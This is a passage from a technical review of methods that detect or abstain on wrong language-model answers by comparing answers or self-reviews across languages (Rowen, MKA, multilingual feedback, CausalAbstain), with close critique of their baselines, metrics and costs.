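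Ding and colleagues also report a detection accuracy of 59.0% on TruthfulQA and 73.0% on StrategyQA. If this is the share of first answers that the check correctly classified as right or wrong, it should be compared with a baseline of always giving the more common verdict. We can estimate that baseline from self-reflection and debate, two methods that use gpt-3.5-turbo without search. They were right 43% and 51% of the time on TruthfulQA, so the baseline would be between 51% and 57%. On StrategyQA it would be between 62% and 66%. If Rowen's first answers were about as accurate, the check beat the baseline by 2 to 8 points on TruthfulQA and by 7 to 11 on StrategyQA. These gains are modest, and they make the check look much less impressive than the final scores do.

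### Against other detectors in the same pipeline

Ding and colleagues ran a fairer test of the check by keeping the search and repair steps the same and swapping in several other detectors. Two of these detectors require word probabilities, which the researchers took from a small Llama 2 model instead of gpt-3.5-turbo.

| Detector | TruthfulQA score | Questions searched | StrategyQA score | Questions searched |
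|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average word probability | 50.19 | 46.5% | 71.50 | 23.0% |
| Average word entropy | 52.22 | 59.0% | 72.00 | 26.5% |
| SelfCheckGPT, three versions combined | 53.10 | 51.3% | 69.50 | 30.0% |
| SAC3, rewording only | 51.02 | 24.5% | 65.50 | 24.0% |
| SAC3, rewording and second model | 52.22 | 20.8% | 67.00 | 24.5% |
| Rowen, both checks | 59.34 | 23.0% | 75.60 | 20.0% |

Rowen has the best score on both sets while searching about as rarely as SAC3. More searching did not lead to better answers. Word entropy triggered a search for 59% of TruthfulQA questions and still scored seven points lower than Rowen.

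This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of language, because the Rowen row includes the second model. The language check alone scored 57.39 on TruthfulQA and 74.00 on StrategyQA, still above every rival, but some of that lead must come from something other than language. With a second model, SAC3 and Rowen both reword the question and consult that model, and neither uses a second language. Yet Rowen's version scored 4.07 points higher on TruthfulQA and 5.40 higher on StrategyQA. The choice of second model, the judging prompt or the threshold must account for that difference. Replacing Rowen's second model with a second language adds only 1.10 and 1.60 points.

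The choice of second model alone changed the second-model check's score on TruthfulQA by almost four points. With Qwen-Turbo, the weakest of three Qwen models, the check scored 52.50, about the same as SAC3. It scored 54.09 with Qwen-Plus and 56.29 with Qwen-Max.

The comparison also leaves out the version of SelfCheckGPT that did best in Manakul and colleagues' tests, which uses a language model as judge. Ding and colleagues combined three other versions, which compare answers by embedding similarity, generated quiz questions and short word sequences. Rowen itself uses a language model as judge, so part of its advantage over SelfCheckGPT may come from a better way of comparing answers.

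Tuning could also have raised Rowen's TruthfulQA score. Ding and colleagues report how that score changed with the threshold, the number of rewordings and the weight of the second model's score, and they took their headline result from the same question set. Settings that suit one set of questions usually do a little worse on new ones. On StrategyQA, the rival detectors' scores are all multiples of half a point, as they would be on a sample of 200 questions, where the standard error is about 3 points. Rowen's 75.6 is not such a multiple, so it may come from a different sample. Its 3.6-point lead over word entropy on StrategyQA is therefore weak evidence.

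Ding and colleagues also applied the language check to the original question instead of to rewordings, and it scored 55.34 on TruthfulQA and 72.00 on StrategyQA. Rewording the question added about two points on each, but less than half a point for the second-model check. No version of Rowen compares English answers with other English answers under the same prompts and threshold, the control that would show what Chinese adds.

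### German, French or Chinese

Ding and colleagues repeated the TruthfulQA test with other check languages:

| Check language | Difference from English, as Ding and colleagues rate it | TruthfulQA score |
|---|---|---|
| German | Low | 50.55 |
| French | Medium | 52.26 |
| Chinese | High | 57.39 |

They attribute the pattern to culture. English and German are related languages that share many references, so a misconception common among English speakers is likely to appear in German too, but may not appear in Chinese writing. This explanation is plausible for TruthfulQA. If a false belief about, say, a European proverb never spread in China, the Chinese answer is more likely to contradict it.

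Three languages are too few to establish this, and Chinese differs from German in other relevant ways. Gpt-3.5-turbo may have answered less accurately in Chinese, or translated less reliably into it. Either would produce more disagreements and so more searches, which could raise the final score even if the extra disagreements were unrelated to errors. Search rates for each language would help to separate these explanations, but Ding and colleagues report only the scores. The threshold of 0.6 may also suit Chinese better than German. If German answers match English ones more often, a German check would need a higher threshold to trigger the same number of searches.

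Whatever the cause, the choice of language changes the score by 6.84 points. That is more than the Chinese check's 4.29-point lead over SelfCheckGPT, the best rival detector tested in the same pipeline on TruthfulQA. With German, the check did slightly worse than multi-agent debate. With French, it did no better than word entropy from a small stand-in model, and worse than SelfCheckGPT in English. Using a second language is therefore not enough by itself, and the evidence for Rowen's language check comes from its results with Chinese.

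### What the check costs

Ding and colleagues report that the language check takes six model calls per question on TruthfulQA and five on StrategyQA, about the same as multi-agent debate. But the steps add up to 26 calls: one for the first answer, one for writing the rewordings, six for translating them, twelve for answering and six for judging. A search adds two more. The reported figures may count stages instead of calls, since Ding and colleagues recommend sending the calls within a stage in parallel, which reduces the waiting time but not the cost.

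The combined version made 1.5 retrieval calls per question on TruthfulQA and 0.5 on StrategyQA. Factool, a fact-checking system that looks up individual claims, made 12.5 and 11.6. Adaptive-RAG, which uses a trained classifier to decide from the question alone whether to search, made 0.9 and 1.4.

### Other models and question sets

Ding and colleagues also ran Rowen on three open models from Alibaba: Qwen1.5-14B, Qwen2-7B and Qwen2-72B. They report that its TruthfulQA scores on these models nearly matched the baselines' scores on ChatGPT, which puts them close to 50, well below the 57 to 59 Rowen reached on gpt-3.5-turbo. The comparison with the baselines is weak evidence about the check, because the baselines ran on a different model. Ding and colleagues left out the Llama models because those wrote poorer Chinese, which limits the method to models that are strong in both languages.

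Two further question sets, Natural Questions and TriviaQA, have short factual answers, which suit cross-lingual checks best. With the language check, 38.08% of answers on Natural Questions exactly matched the reference, compared with 37.36% with the second model and 39.98% with both. Adaptive-RAG reached 35.04%, and FLARE, which searches when the model gives a word a low probability, reached 32.50%. The gaps were wider on TriviaQA, where the language check scored 66.50%, both checks together 69.04%, FLARE 59.00% and Adaptive-RAG 58.00%.

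### An independent test

*Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues, 2025) compared 35 ways of deciding when to search, including Rowen. Every method used Llama 3.1 8B and searched a copy of Wikipedia instead of the web. The paper took 500 questions from each of six datasets. The last three datasets in the table below contain questions whose answers require combining several facts.

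Unlike Ding and colleagues, they measured detection separately from the final answers, by asking how well each score separated the questions that the model could answer without searching from those it could not. Two of the methods they tested use same-language resampling. Lexical similarity compares the wording of the sampled answers, and a graph-based score estimates how far the samples split into groups. The AUROCs were:

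| Question set | Rowen's language check | Lexical similarity | Graph-based score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| SQuAD | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| TriviaQA | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| HotpotQA | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| MuSiQue | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.62 |

The language check did no better than chance on any set. Values below 0.5 suggest that someone may have reversed the score, because Rowen's average is high when answers agree and a detector's score should be high when they conflict. But a sign error alone can't explain the poor result, because correcting it would give only 0.50 to 0.56, still below both resampling methods on every set.

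A more basic failure is that the language check seems to have given nearly all questions the same verdict. On all six sets, its accuracy equals, to two decimals, the share of questions that the model got right without searching: 0.45 on Natural Questions, 0.18 on SQuAD, 0.64 on TriviaQA and so on. A check that trusted every answer would get exactly these figures, but then the system should never search, and the same runs made 7 to 9.5 retrieval calls per question. If the labels were reversed, the figures would fit a check that distrusted every answer.

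Weak Chinese could explain some of this, since Moskvoretskii and colleagues used a model from the family that Ding and colleagues had excluded for that reason. It can't explain all of it, because the second-model check, which doesn't rely on Chinese, also scored low, between 0.44 and 0.51. The combination scored between 0.41 and 0.49. Something common to all three versions failed, perhaps a threshold tuned for gpt-3.5-turbo or a judging prompt that a small model could not follow. The test is strong evidence that Rowen does not carry over to a new model without adjustment, but much weaker evidence about cross-lingual disagreement itself.

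Results for the final answers were more mixed. More answers contained the correct one with the language check than with lexical similarity on TriviaQA (65.6% against 64.6%), 2WikiMultiHopQA (44.4% against 37.6%) and, marginally, MuSiQue. Fewer did on Natural Questions (49.4% against 51.2%), HotpotQA (35.4% against 41.0%) and SQuAD (19.6% against 31.8%). A method whose detector works no better than chance can still produce competitive answers if it searches often enough, so Rowen's scores on TruthfulQA and StrategyQA are weak evidence of how well its detector works.

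Moskvoretskii and colleagues counted 29 to 42 model calls per question for the language check and 53 to 80 for the combination. The low end of 29 is close to the 28 calls that the steps require when there is a search. They count at most two calls for the resampling methods, but leave out the extra samples those methods compare. With ten samples, the true number would be around a dozen, still less than half of what Rowen's language check needs.

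## Translating answers back and abstaining when they differ

Rowen has the model judge whether an English answer and a Chinese answer mean the same thing. Multilingual Knowledge Abstention (MKA) first translates every answer into the user's language, so it only has to compare answers within one language. When the answers differ too much, MKA abstains instead of searching.

Zhaofeng Wu contributed the idea. The original proposal, which Si, Hashimoto and Yang reproduce in *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), gives a hypothetical example in which a model is asked which city will host the 2048 Olympics. It answers Beijing in Chinese, New York in English and Madrid in Spanish, and the conflict shows that it is making the answers up. In *MKA*, Duwal (2025) built the system and tested it on multiple-choice questions.

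### From six answers to one confidence score

The procedure has six steps:

1. NLLB-200, a translation model from Meta, translates the question and its options into six check languages.
2. The model under test answers in each of them.
3. NLLB-200 translates the six answers back into the question language.
4. The system picks the answer whose spelling is most similar, on average, to that of all six.
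5. It computes a confidence score from how close the other five answers are in meaning to the picked one.
6. It gives the picked answer if the score reaches a cutoff, and abstains otherwise.

For step 4, the system represents each answer $a_i$ by a list $v_i$ of its character n-grams, which are short runs of letters such as "cor", "ort" and "rte". The cosine similarity of two lists is 1 if they have the same runs in the same proportions and 0 if they share none. With $n = 6$ answers, the system picks number

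$$i^* = \arg\max_i \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \cos(v_i, v_j).$$

Step 5 uses sentence embeddings instead, so it compares meaning and not spelling. If $e_s$ is the embedding of the picked answer and $e_i$ that of another answer, the confidence is

$$C = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i \ne s} w_i \cos(e_s, e_i), \qquad w_i = \begin{cases} 1.5 & \text{if } \cos(e_s, e_i) > 0.8 \\ 1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

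The extra weight reflects an assumption that a few very similar answers are better evidence than many loosely similar ones.

Unlike in Rowen, the check languages also supply the answer, so the model answers in the user's language only if that language is one of the six. But the score applies to the answer the user receives, which Rowen's does not.

### A worked example

Duwal gives an example in English. The question asks which part of the brain is least developed at birth, and the right option is "cortex". The check languages include English itself:

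| Check language | Model's answer | After translation into English | Similarity to picked answer | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | cortex | the cortex | (picked) | |
| German | Kortex | The cortex | 1.000 | 1.5 |
| French | [cortex] | [Cortex] What is it? | 0.496 | 1 |
| Spanish | [corteza] | [crust] | 0.185 | 1 |
| Chinese | 皮层 | The cortex | 1.000 | 1.5 |
| Portuguese | córtex | the cortex | 1.000 | 1.5 |

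The confidence is

$$C = \frac{1.5 + 0.496 + 0.185 + 1.5 + 1.5}{5} = \frac{5.181}{5} \approx 1.036.$$

Duwal reports a score of 1.000, probably because the system caps the score at 1. Without the extra weight, the average similarity would be 0.736, even though the model chose the right option in all six languages. Translation errors caused the two low similarities. The translator added a question to the French answer and chose the wrong meaning of the Spanish "corteza", which can mean "cortex" or "crust".

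The weights also affect how many answers have to agree. Suppose that matching answers have a similarity of 1 and unrelated answers 0.3. If $k$ of the other five match the picked answer, then

$$C = \frac{1.5k + 0.3(5-k)}{5} = 0.3 + 0.24k.$$

One match gives 0.54 and two give 0.78. Duwal's cutoffs, which range from 0.58 for Qwen2.5 7B to 0.70 for Aya Expanse 8B, all fall between these values. Under these assumptions, every cutoff therefore has the model answer only when at least three of the six answers agree.

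Requiring three of six answers to agree is a weak test when a question has four options. A model guessing at random in all six languages would meet it 65% of the time. Chance agreement would be much rarer on open questions, which have many possible wrong answers, but Duwal tested only multiple-choice ones.

### Gains in four languages and losses in two

Duwal used 200 questions from a multilingual version of MMLU, in six question languages. The five open models were Aya Expanse 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 in three sizes (2, 9 and 27 billion parameters). Each model ran with three sets of check languages, grouped by how much text and how many tools exist for them:

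- The high-resource set was English, German, French, Spanish, Chinese and Portuguese.
- The mid-resource set was Greek, Hebrew, Hindi, Indonesian, Ukrainian and Vietnamese.
- The low-resource set was Telugu, Nepali, Maithili, Bhojpuri, Yoruba and Zulu.

For comparison, the same models answered once in the language of the question, without abstaining. An answer counted as correct if its embedding and the correct option's embedding had a similarity of at least about 0.85. Duwal could not require an exact match because translation often changes the wording.

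The table compares the best effective accuracy without MKA to the best with it. Effective accuracy combines right answers, abstentions and coverage.

| Question language | Best without MKA | Best with MKA | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 0.245 (Qwen2.5 7B) | 0.420 (Gemma 2 27B, low-resource set) | +71.2% |
| Indonesian | 0.435 (Aya and Gemma 2 27B) | 0.528 (Gemma 2 27B, high-resource set) | +21.4% |
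| Swahili | 0.285 (Aya) | 0.342 (Aya, mid-resource set) | +20.1% |
| English | 0.620 (Gemma 2 27B) | 0.716 (Gemma 2 27B, high-resource set) | +15.5% |
| Japanese | 0.515 (Aya) | 0.455 (Gemma 2 27B, high-resource set) | −11.6% |
| Yoruba | 0.390 (Aya) | 0.294 (Aya, high-resource set) | −24.6% |

Duwal suggests that poor translation may explain the loss in Yoruba. The Bengali and English gains in the abstract are relative changes in effective accuracy, equivalent to 17 and 10 points, although the abstract calls them accuracy improvements.

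### How effective accuracy treats abstention

Duwal adds the correct answers to the correct abstentions (those where the withheld answer was wrong), divides by the number of questions, and multiplies by coverage:

$$\text{effective accuracy} = \frac{\text{correct answers} + \text{correct abstentions}}{\text{all questions}} \times \text{coverage}.$$

Without the last factor, a very poor model could score 1 by giving its only right answer and abstaining on everything else. For a model that answers every question, effective accuracy equals ordinary accuracy.

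Duwal notes that the measure favours answering over abstaining. For weak models, however, it favours abstaining, even at random. Take a model that gets a share $p$ of questions right and answers a randomly chosen share $c$ of them. Its effective accuracy is

$$E(c) = c\,\bigl[\,pc + (1-p)(1-c)\,\bigr].$$

If $p$ is below one third, this is highest when the model answers only part of the questions:

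$$c^* = \frac{1-p}{2(1-2p)}, \qquad E(c^*) = \frac{(1-p)^2}{4(1-2p)}.$$

With $p = 0.245$, the best score without MKA in Bengali, the model scores highest by answering 74% of the questions. Its score is then 0.279, a relative gain of 14% from abstentions that carry no information. Even a model that is always wrong can score 0.25 by abstaining on half the questions.

This makes the scores of the weakest models hard to interpret. Gemma 2 2B got 8% of the Yoruba questions right without MKA and scored between 0.25 and 0.28 with it, but random abstention would also have raised its score to 0.25. All fifteen Yoruba scores with MKA lie between 0.236 and 0.294, so a system with no knowledge of the answers could have come close to them. But random abstention can't raise a score above one third, so it doesn't explain the best results in Bengali, English and Indonesian.

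Good abstention, meanwhile, may earn no credit at all. A perfect detector would withhold every wrong answer and no right one. The first factor would be 1 and coverage would be $p$, so the system would score $p$, exactly what it would have scored by never abstaining. The highest possible score goes to a system that gives all its right answers and also half of its wrong ones:

$$E_{\max} = \left(\frac{1+p}{2}\right)^2.$$

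We can see the same problem in results from another experiment. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) reports how often two models were wrong when they answered only the questions on which they were most confident. Effective accuracy follows from those error rates:

| Coverage | Qwen in English: error | Qwen in English: effective accuracy | Jais in Arabic: error | Jais in Arabic: effective accuracy |
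|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 43.9% | 0.561 | 69.2% | 0.308 |
| 80% | 38.6% | 0.497 | 68.3% | 0.319 |
| 60% | 30.8% | 0.402 | 65.8% | 0.301 |
| 20% | 9.8% | 0.120 | 54.3% | 0.135 |

Abstaining made Qwen's answers far more reliable but lowered its effective accuracy at every step. Withholding a fifth of Jais's answers barely changed its error rate but raised its effective accuracy.

The usual alternative is a risk-coverage curve, which *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) defines as the error rate among answered questions, plotted against coverage as the cutoff changes. The curve keeps error and coverage separate, so readers can decide how much coverage to give up. Duwal also plots accuracy on answered questions against coverage, but the main gains Duwal reports are in effective accuracy.

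### Better answers or better abstentions

A system can raise its effective accuracy by getting more answers right or by choosing better when to abstain. Suppose one system answers all of 1,000 questions and gets 420 right. Another answers 600 and gets 325 right, and 375 of the 400 answers it withholds would have been wrong. Both have an effective accuracy of 0.42, but only the second detects any of its wrong answers.

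The upper limit on the score helps separate the two effects. Gemma 2 27B alone got 62.0% of the English questions right, and even perfect abstention could not have raised its score above $(1.62/2)^2 \approx 0.656$. With MKA it scored 0.716, so at least 69% of the answers MKA picked must have been right before any abstention. That minimum is 45% in Indonesian, against 43.5% for the best model alone, and 29.5% in Bengali, against 24.5%. In Swahili, better abstention could account for the whole gain.

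At least part of the improvement in three languages therefore comes from picking better answers rather than detecting wrong ones. Asking in a language the model handles better may be enough. For example, a system could get the same benefit by translating a Bengali question into English and never abstaining.

Some of the improvement may also come from how the experiment graded answers. Guessing among four options should give about 25% accuracy, with a standard error of about 3 points on 200 questions. Eight of the thirty scores without MKA are about three or more standard errors below that, including 5.5% for Gemma 2 2B in Bengali and 10.5% for Gemma 2 9B. Ignorance alone rarely makes a model score so far below chance. The models may have answered in the wrong format, or the similarity test may have rejected right answers. Duwal also found that results varied with the wording of the prompt,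 especially for Qwen. If MKA's extra processing produced answers that were easier to match, its scores would rise without any gain in knowledge.

The grading may also make the abstentions look better than they are. MKA uses the same embedding model to compute confidence and to decide whether an answer is right. If the translator garbles a right answer, it can look unlike both the other answers and the correct option. Withholding it then counts as a correct abstention, even though the original answer was right.

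Another problem with the Bengali gain is that it compares two different models. Qwen2.5 7B scored best without MKA, and Gemma 2 27B scored best with it. Gemma's own gain was even larger, from 0.155 to 0.420, but 0.155 is one of the scores well below chance. Qwen's score rose from 0.245 to 0.375 with its best set of check languages.

Comparing only the best results also favours MKA, because its best score in each question language is chosen from fifteen combinations of model and check languages, while the best score without it is chosen from five models. In English, averaging over the three sets of check languages lowers Gemma 2 27B's score with MKA to 0.584, below the 0.620 it reached without MKA. This bias is limited, though, because choosing the high-resource set in advance would have kept the full gains in English and Indonesian and most of the gains in the other two languages.

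### The cutoff and the missing comparison

Duwal tried 50 cutoffs for each model, kept the one with the highest average score over that model's 18 runs, and reported the scores from those same runs. This probably inflated the results only slightly, because Duwal chose just one number per model. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain across Languages via Multilingual Feedback* (2024), an earlier study of abstention, avoids the problem by tuning on 200 questions and testing on 800 others.

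Using one cutoff for all question languages may matter more. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) tests how well a model's confidence identifies its errors in different languages. On XNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, 8% of the more confident half of the system's decisions were wrong in English, but up to 29% were wrong in other languages, with Urdu the worst. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), a study of more than 100 languages, also finds that confidence is less reliable outside English. For Llama 3, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was 4.6% in English and 23.1% in other languages. Neither paper measures confidence by comparing translated answers, but MKA has another reason to need different cutoffs, because poor translation lowers the similarity between answers that agree.

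The experiment's most serious gap is that it didn't test whether repeated answers in one language would have worked as well. The original proposal included this comparison and a cutoff tuned on separate validation questions. Si and colleagues had randomly assigned research ideas to experts to see how the ideas worked in practice, and allowed changes to baselines and other experimental details. Reviewers who did not know where the idea came from gave the finished project 5.4 out of 10 for soundness and 4.0 overall, close to the averages for human ideas in the study.

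A fair test would give both methods the same number of answers. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) does this across models, comparing ten answers from one model with two answers from each of five. Among the 5% of cases where a model's own samples agreed most, the other models disagreed more when the answer was wrong. An equivalent test of MKA would compare six answers in English with one answer in each of six languages, using the same matcher and reporting AUROC for both.

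Even without that test, the English results give some support to asking in several well-resourced languages. With the high-resource set, all five models scored higher than they did alone:

| Model | Alone | With high-resource check languages |
|---|---|---|
| Aya Expanse 8B | 0.510 | 0.540 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.435 | 0.514 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.405 | 0.431 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.510 | 0.645 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.620 | 0.716 |

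None of these models scored below guessing in English, so random abstention could not have produced the gains. Several gains are small relative to the standard error, which is about 3.5 points for an accuracy of 0.5 on 200 questions, but they are all in the same direction. The other two sets of check languages lowered nine of the ten English scores. Asking in several languages therefore helped only when the model and the translator were both likely to handle those languages well.

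MKA can lower scores when the model already does well in the user's language. In Japanese, Aya scored 0.515 without MKA and no more than 0.358 with any of the three sets of check languages. None of those sets includes Japanese, so MKA left out the language in which the model answered best.

### Later work with translated answers

Later researchers have used back-translation mainly to evaluate models. *Facts Do Care About Your Language* (2025) asked two Llama 3.1 models 54 school-level questions in twelve languages, translated the answers into English with Google Translate, and searched them for words that a correct answer should contain. This method needs a list of those words for each question, so it can't flag errors on questions that don't have one.

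*Found in Translation* (2025) is closer to MKA because it translates answers back and compares them with one another. It measures a model's consistency across languages and includes a control for the effects of back-translation. But measuring consistency is not the same as measuring error detection. As *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) points out, a model that is always right is also always consistent, so greater accuracy alone can make a model look more consistent.

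Other researchers report AUROC across languages, but for different kinds of confidence score. *Shared Doubt* (Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov, 2026) studies whether confidence estimation can work in new languages without retraining. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) reports AUROCs in five languages for detectors that include same-language sampling. Its scores vary by only about 0.02 between runs, so they are precise enough to serve as a comparison for a method like MKA. None of these works gives an AUROC for disagreement between back-translated answers.

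Numerical answers to mathematics problems can be combined without translating them back, since numbers look much the same in every language. *Multilingual Verifier Bias in RLVR* (2026) samples several answers to each problem in three languages. Its selection rule counts votes from all three but picks only from answers that also appeared in the user's language. This keeps the model's own answers as candidates, whereas MKA can discard them. With Qwen3-8B, the rule corrected 24 wrong answers from a majority vote in the user's language and replaced 3 correct ones with wrong ones. A more cautious version, which overrode the majority vote only when both other languages supported an answer, kept 22 of the corrections and replaced 2 correct answers with wrong ones.

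## Having the model review its answer in other languages

Rowen and MKA have the model answer the question separately in each language. Other methods keep a single answer and ask the model to criticise it in several languages. The model then judges whether the answer is right, so the system doesn't have to match free-form answers across languages.

Feng, Shi and colleagues proposed this in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain across Languages via Multilingual Feedback*. Their method has three steps:

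1. The model answers the question.
2. It reviews the answer three times, each time writing a paragraph about its correctness in a different language.
3. It reads the question, the answer and the reviews, and judges the answer true or false. If the verdict is "false", the system abstains.

The model writes its reviews in other languages but keeps the question and answer in the original language. For a Tamil question, for example, it writes reviews in Malayalam, Marathi and Kannada. Leaving the question untranslated avoids translation errors, but it may make less use of what the model learned from text in the other languages.

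### Choosing the languages

Feng and colleagues expected reviews in languages related to the user's to be the most useful. To find related languages, they used Lang2vec, a database that describes languages numerically in six respects, including grammar, geography, sound system and ancestry. They averaged the six comparisons and took the three closest languages. The selections are sensible for Bengali (Hindi, Telugu and Nepali) but strange for Slovak (Chinese, Arabic and Danish), possibly because the database has gaps.

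They tested GPT-4, an early version of ChatGPT, and Aya-13B, an open model trained for many languages. All three are several generations old, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest. The main question sets were machine-translated versions of MMLU and of HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a short description. The table shows the average abstention accuracy in seven low-resource South Asian languages, depending on the language of the reviews:

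| Model and question set | Question's language | English | Random languages | Related languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-13B, MMLU | 0.551 | 0.599 | 0.583 | 0.635 |
| Aya-13B, HellaSwag | 0.501 | 0.527 | 0.551 | 0.577 |
| GPT-4, MMLU | 0.613 | 0.617 | 0.631 | 0.678 |
| GPT-4, HellaSwag | 0.478 | 0.421 | 0.457 | 0.592 |

Abstention accuracy is the share of questions on which the system gives a right answer or withholds a wrong one. It is the same as Duwal's effective accuracy without the coverage factor.

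Reviews in related languages did best in every row. Feng and colleagues also compared the method with nine others, which used signals including word probabilities, stated confidence, extra training, self-review and repeated sampling. They report a relative gain of up to 9.2% for low-resource languages. This figure matches GPT-4's result on MMLU, where the method scored 5.7 percentage points above the best alternative, which averaged about 0.621. That alternative translated the question into English and used the abstention decision reached there. On HellaSwag, the gains over the best alternative were below 2 points for both models. In high-resource languages, GPT-4 did no better on MMLU with reviews in related languages (0.785) than with reviews in English (0.789).

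### A score that constant abstention would beat

A weak model can score well on abstention accuracy by refusing to answer. One rival method asks the model whether its answer is right. In the low-resource languages, Aya-13B approved nearly all of its MMLU answers under this method and had an abstention accuracy of 0.337, so it must have got about a third of the questions right. A system that always abstained would therefore have scored about 0.66, which is higher than the 0.635 for reviews in related languages.

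The reviews still carried some information. Feng and colleagues report two further measures for Aya-13B, the accuracy of the answers it gave and the surplus of right answers over wrong ones. Together these give the approximate coverage:

| Method (Aya-13B, MMLU, low-resource languages) | Coverage | Accuracy of answers given |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews in related languages | 27% | 44.7% |
| Reviews in English | 31% | 38.8% |
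| Reviews in random languages | 24% | 36.4% |
| Agreement among repeated answers | 24% | 38.8% |

At similar coverage, reviews in related languages selected better answers than the other three methods. Even so, more than half of the answers that reached the user were wrong.

The benefit seems to come from differences in the reviews' content. Feng and colleagues had GPT-4 translate the reviews into English and classify how they related to one another. Related languages produced more conflicting reviews than the other settings, and abstention decisions were most accurate when the reviews conflicted. When they kept the content of the reviews the same and only translated it into different related languages, ChatGPT's abstention accuracy in low-resource languages fell from 0.443 to 0.373. Disagreement therefore matters in these methods too, though it is between reviews rather than answers.

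The number of reviews had an erratic effect. With randomly chosen languages, Aya-13B scored 0.496 with two reviews, 0.583 with three and 0.500 with four. There is no obvious reason why a third review would help so much and a fourth would undo the gain. Feng and colleagues found a standard deviation of only 0.009 when they reran the related-language version in low-resource languages, but differences of a few points between settings may still depend on details of the setup.

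### How much depends on culture

Feng and colleagues call culture a driving factor in abstention. When they chose review languages from the same cultural group, as defined by the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values, ChatGPT's score in low-resource languages rose from 0.443 to 0.532. They also found the largest gaps between high- and low-resource languages in Western subjects such as US and European history, and the smallest in subjects such as physics and electrical engineering.

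A coin toss would score 0.5, so the improved figure is still poor. Choosing languages by phonology alone raised the score to 0.502. Culture does not readily explain that increase, but the amount of training text might. *CausalAbstain* (Sun, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) reused these language settings, and its list for Kannada begins with Arabic, Hindi and Bengali. If those were the cultural choices, two of the three have more training text than the default choices of Telugu, Malayalam and Tamil. Comparing languages with similar amounts of training text would help to separate the two explanations.

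### Deciding whether to use the reviews

An incorrect review may lead the model to reject a correct answer. CausalAbstain tries to detect when the reviews are worth using. The model first judges its answer three times without any review. It then writes three reviews in each of several languages and judges the answer again after each review.

Sun and colleagues borrow two terms from causal inference. The direct effect measures how far the verdicts without reviews are from a coin toss. The indirect effect of a language measures how far reviews in that language move the verdicts. Both use the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. With $D_A$ for the verdicts on the answer alone, $D_{A,i}$ for those after reviews in language $i$, and $D_0$ for a fair coin,

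$$\text{direct} = \mathrm{JSD}(D_A, D_0), \qquad \text{indirect}_i = \mathrm{JSD}(D_{A,i}, D_A).$$

If a share $s$ of the verdicts is "true", the method sets the probability of "true" to

$$P(\text{true}) = \frac{e^{s}}{e^{s}+e^{1-s}}.$$

This pulls the probabilities towards one half, so even three unanimous verdicts give only 0.73.

In one example, the model has to find the smallest positive integer $b$ for which $z^3+z^2+z$ is real, where $z=a+bi$ and $a$ is also a positive integer. The model proposes 6, but the right answer is 11. Without reviews, two of three verdicts are "true", so $P(\text{true})$ is 0.58 and the direct effect is 0.0034. After three reviews in Chinese, only one verdict is "true", so $P(\text{true})$ falls to 0.42 and the indirect effect is 0.0137. Because the indirect effect is larger, the system follows the verdicts given after the reviews and abstains.

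When the model reviews its answer in several languages, the system ignores the reviews only if the direct effect is at least as large as the indirect effect in every language. Otherwise it takes a majority vote over all the verdicts that followed a review, so three languages with three reviews each give nine votes.

The comparison of effects appears to change nothing, because with three verdicts per language, the published rule always gives the same decision as voting on the reviews alone. If reviews in a language reverse the majority, the verdicts have moved past an even split to the other side, so the indirect effect must exceed the direct one. The system therefore ignores the reviews only when no language has reversed the majority, and in that case a vote over the reviews gives the same result.

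Sun and colleagues nevertheless report scores 0.6 to 2.3 points lower for voting on the reviews alone than for the full method. Either the runs differed by chance or the program does something not in the published rule. With GPT-4o on MMLU, ignoring the reviews scored 0.685, voting on them alone scored 0.726 and the full method scored 0.738, so most of the gain came from voting on the reviews.

### Gains over the earlier method

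The table shows abstention accuracy averaged over eight languages, from Chinese and Italian to Nepali and Kannada:

| Model and question set | Feng and colleagues' method | CausalAbstain |
|---|---|---|
| Aya-13B, MMLU | 0.550 | 0.545 |
| Aya-13B, HellaSwag | 0.528 | 0.612 |
| ChatGPT, MMLU | 0.521 | 0.567 |
| ChatGPT, HellaSwag | 0.548 | 0.583 |
| GPT-4o, MMLU | 0.725 | 0.738 |
| GPT-4o, HellaSwag | 0.730 | 0.754 |

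CausalAbstain did better in five of the six cases, but it gained only 1.3 and 2.4 points with GPT-4o, the strongest model. It also uses more computation. Sun and colleagues count ten model calls per question, compared with five for the earlier method, but the steps they describe add up to 22. They used 100 held-out questions to choose the best set of related languages for each question language, which could explain some of the gain.

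Reviewing answers in more languages did not always help. On HellaSwag, ChatGPT scored 0.588 with reviews only in English and 0.583 with reviews in related languages, even though the multilingual version used nine votes and the English version used three. The multilingual version scored 3.1 points higher for GPT-4o and 3.5 points higher for Aya-13B, but the extra votes, rather than the languages, may explain those gains.

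### The language of the question, the answer and the verdict

When a model judges its own answer, the question, the answer and the instruction asking for the verdict can each be in a different language. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, varied the three separately across six languages, using ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and 960 questions from each of three sets. They asked the model whether its answer was correct and measured its confidence as the probability it gave to "True" as the next word, relative to "False". They kept each answer fixed while changing the language of the instruction, which resembles multilingual reviewing except that the model writes no review.

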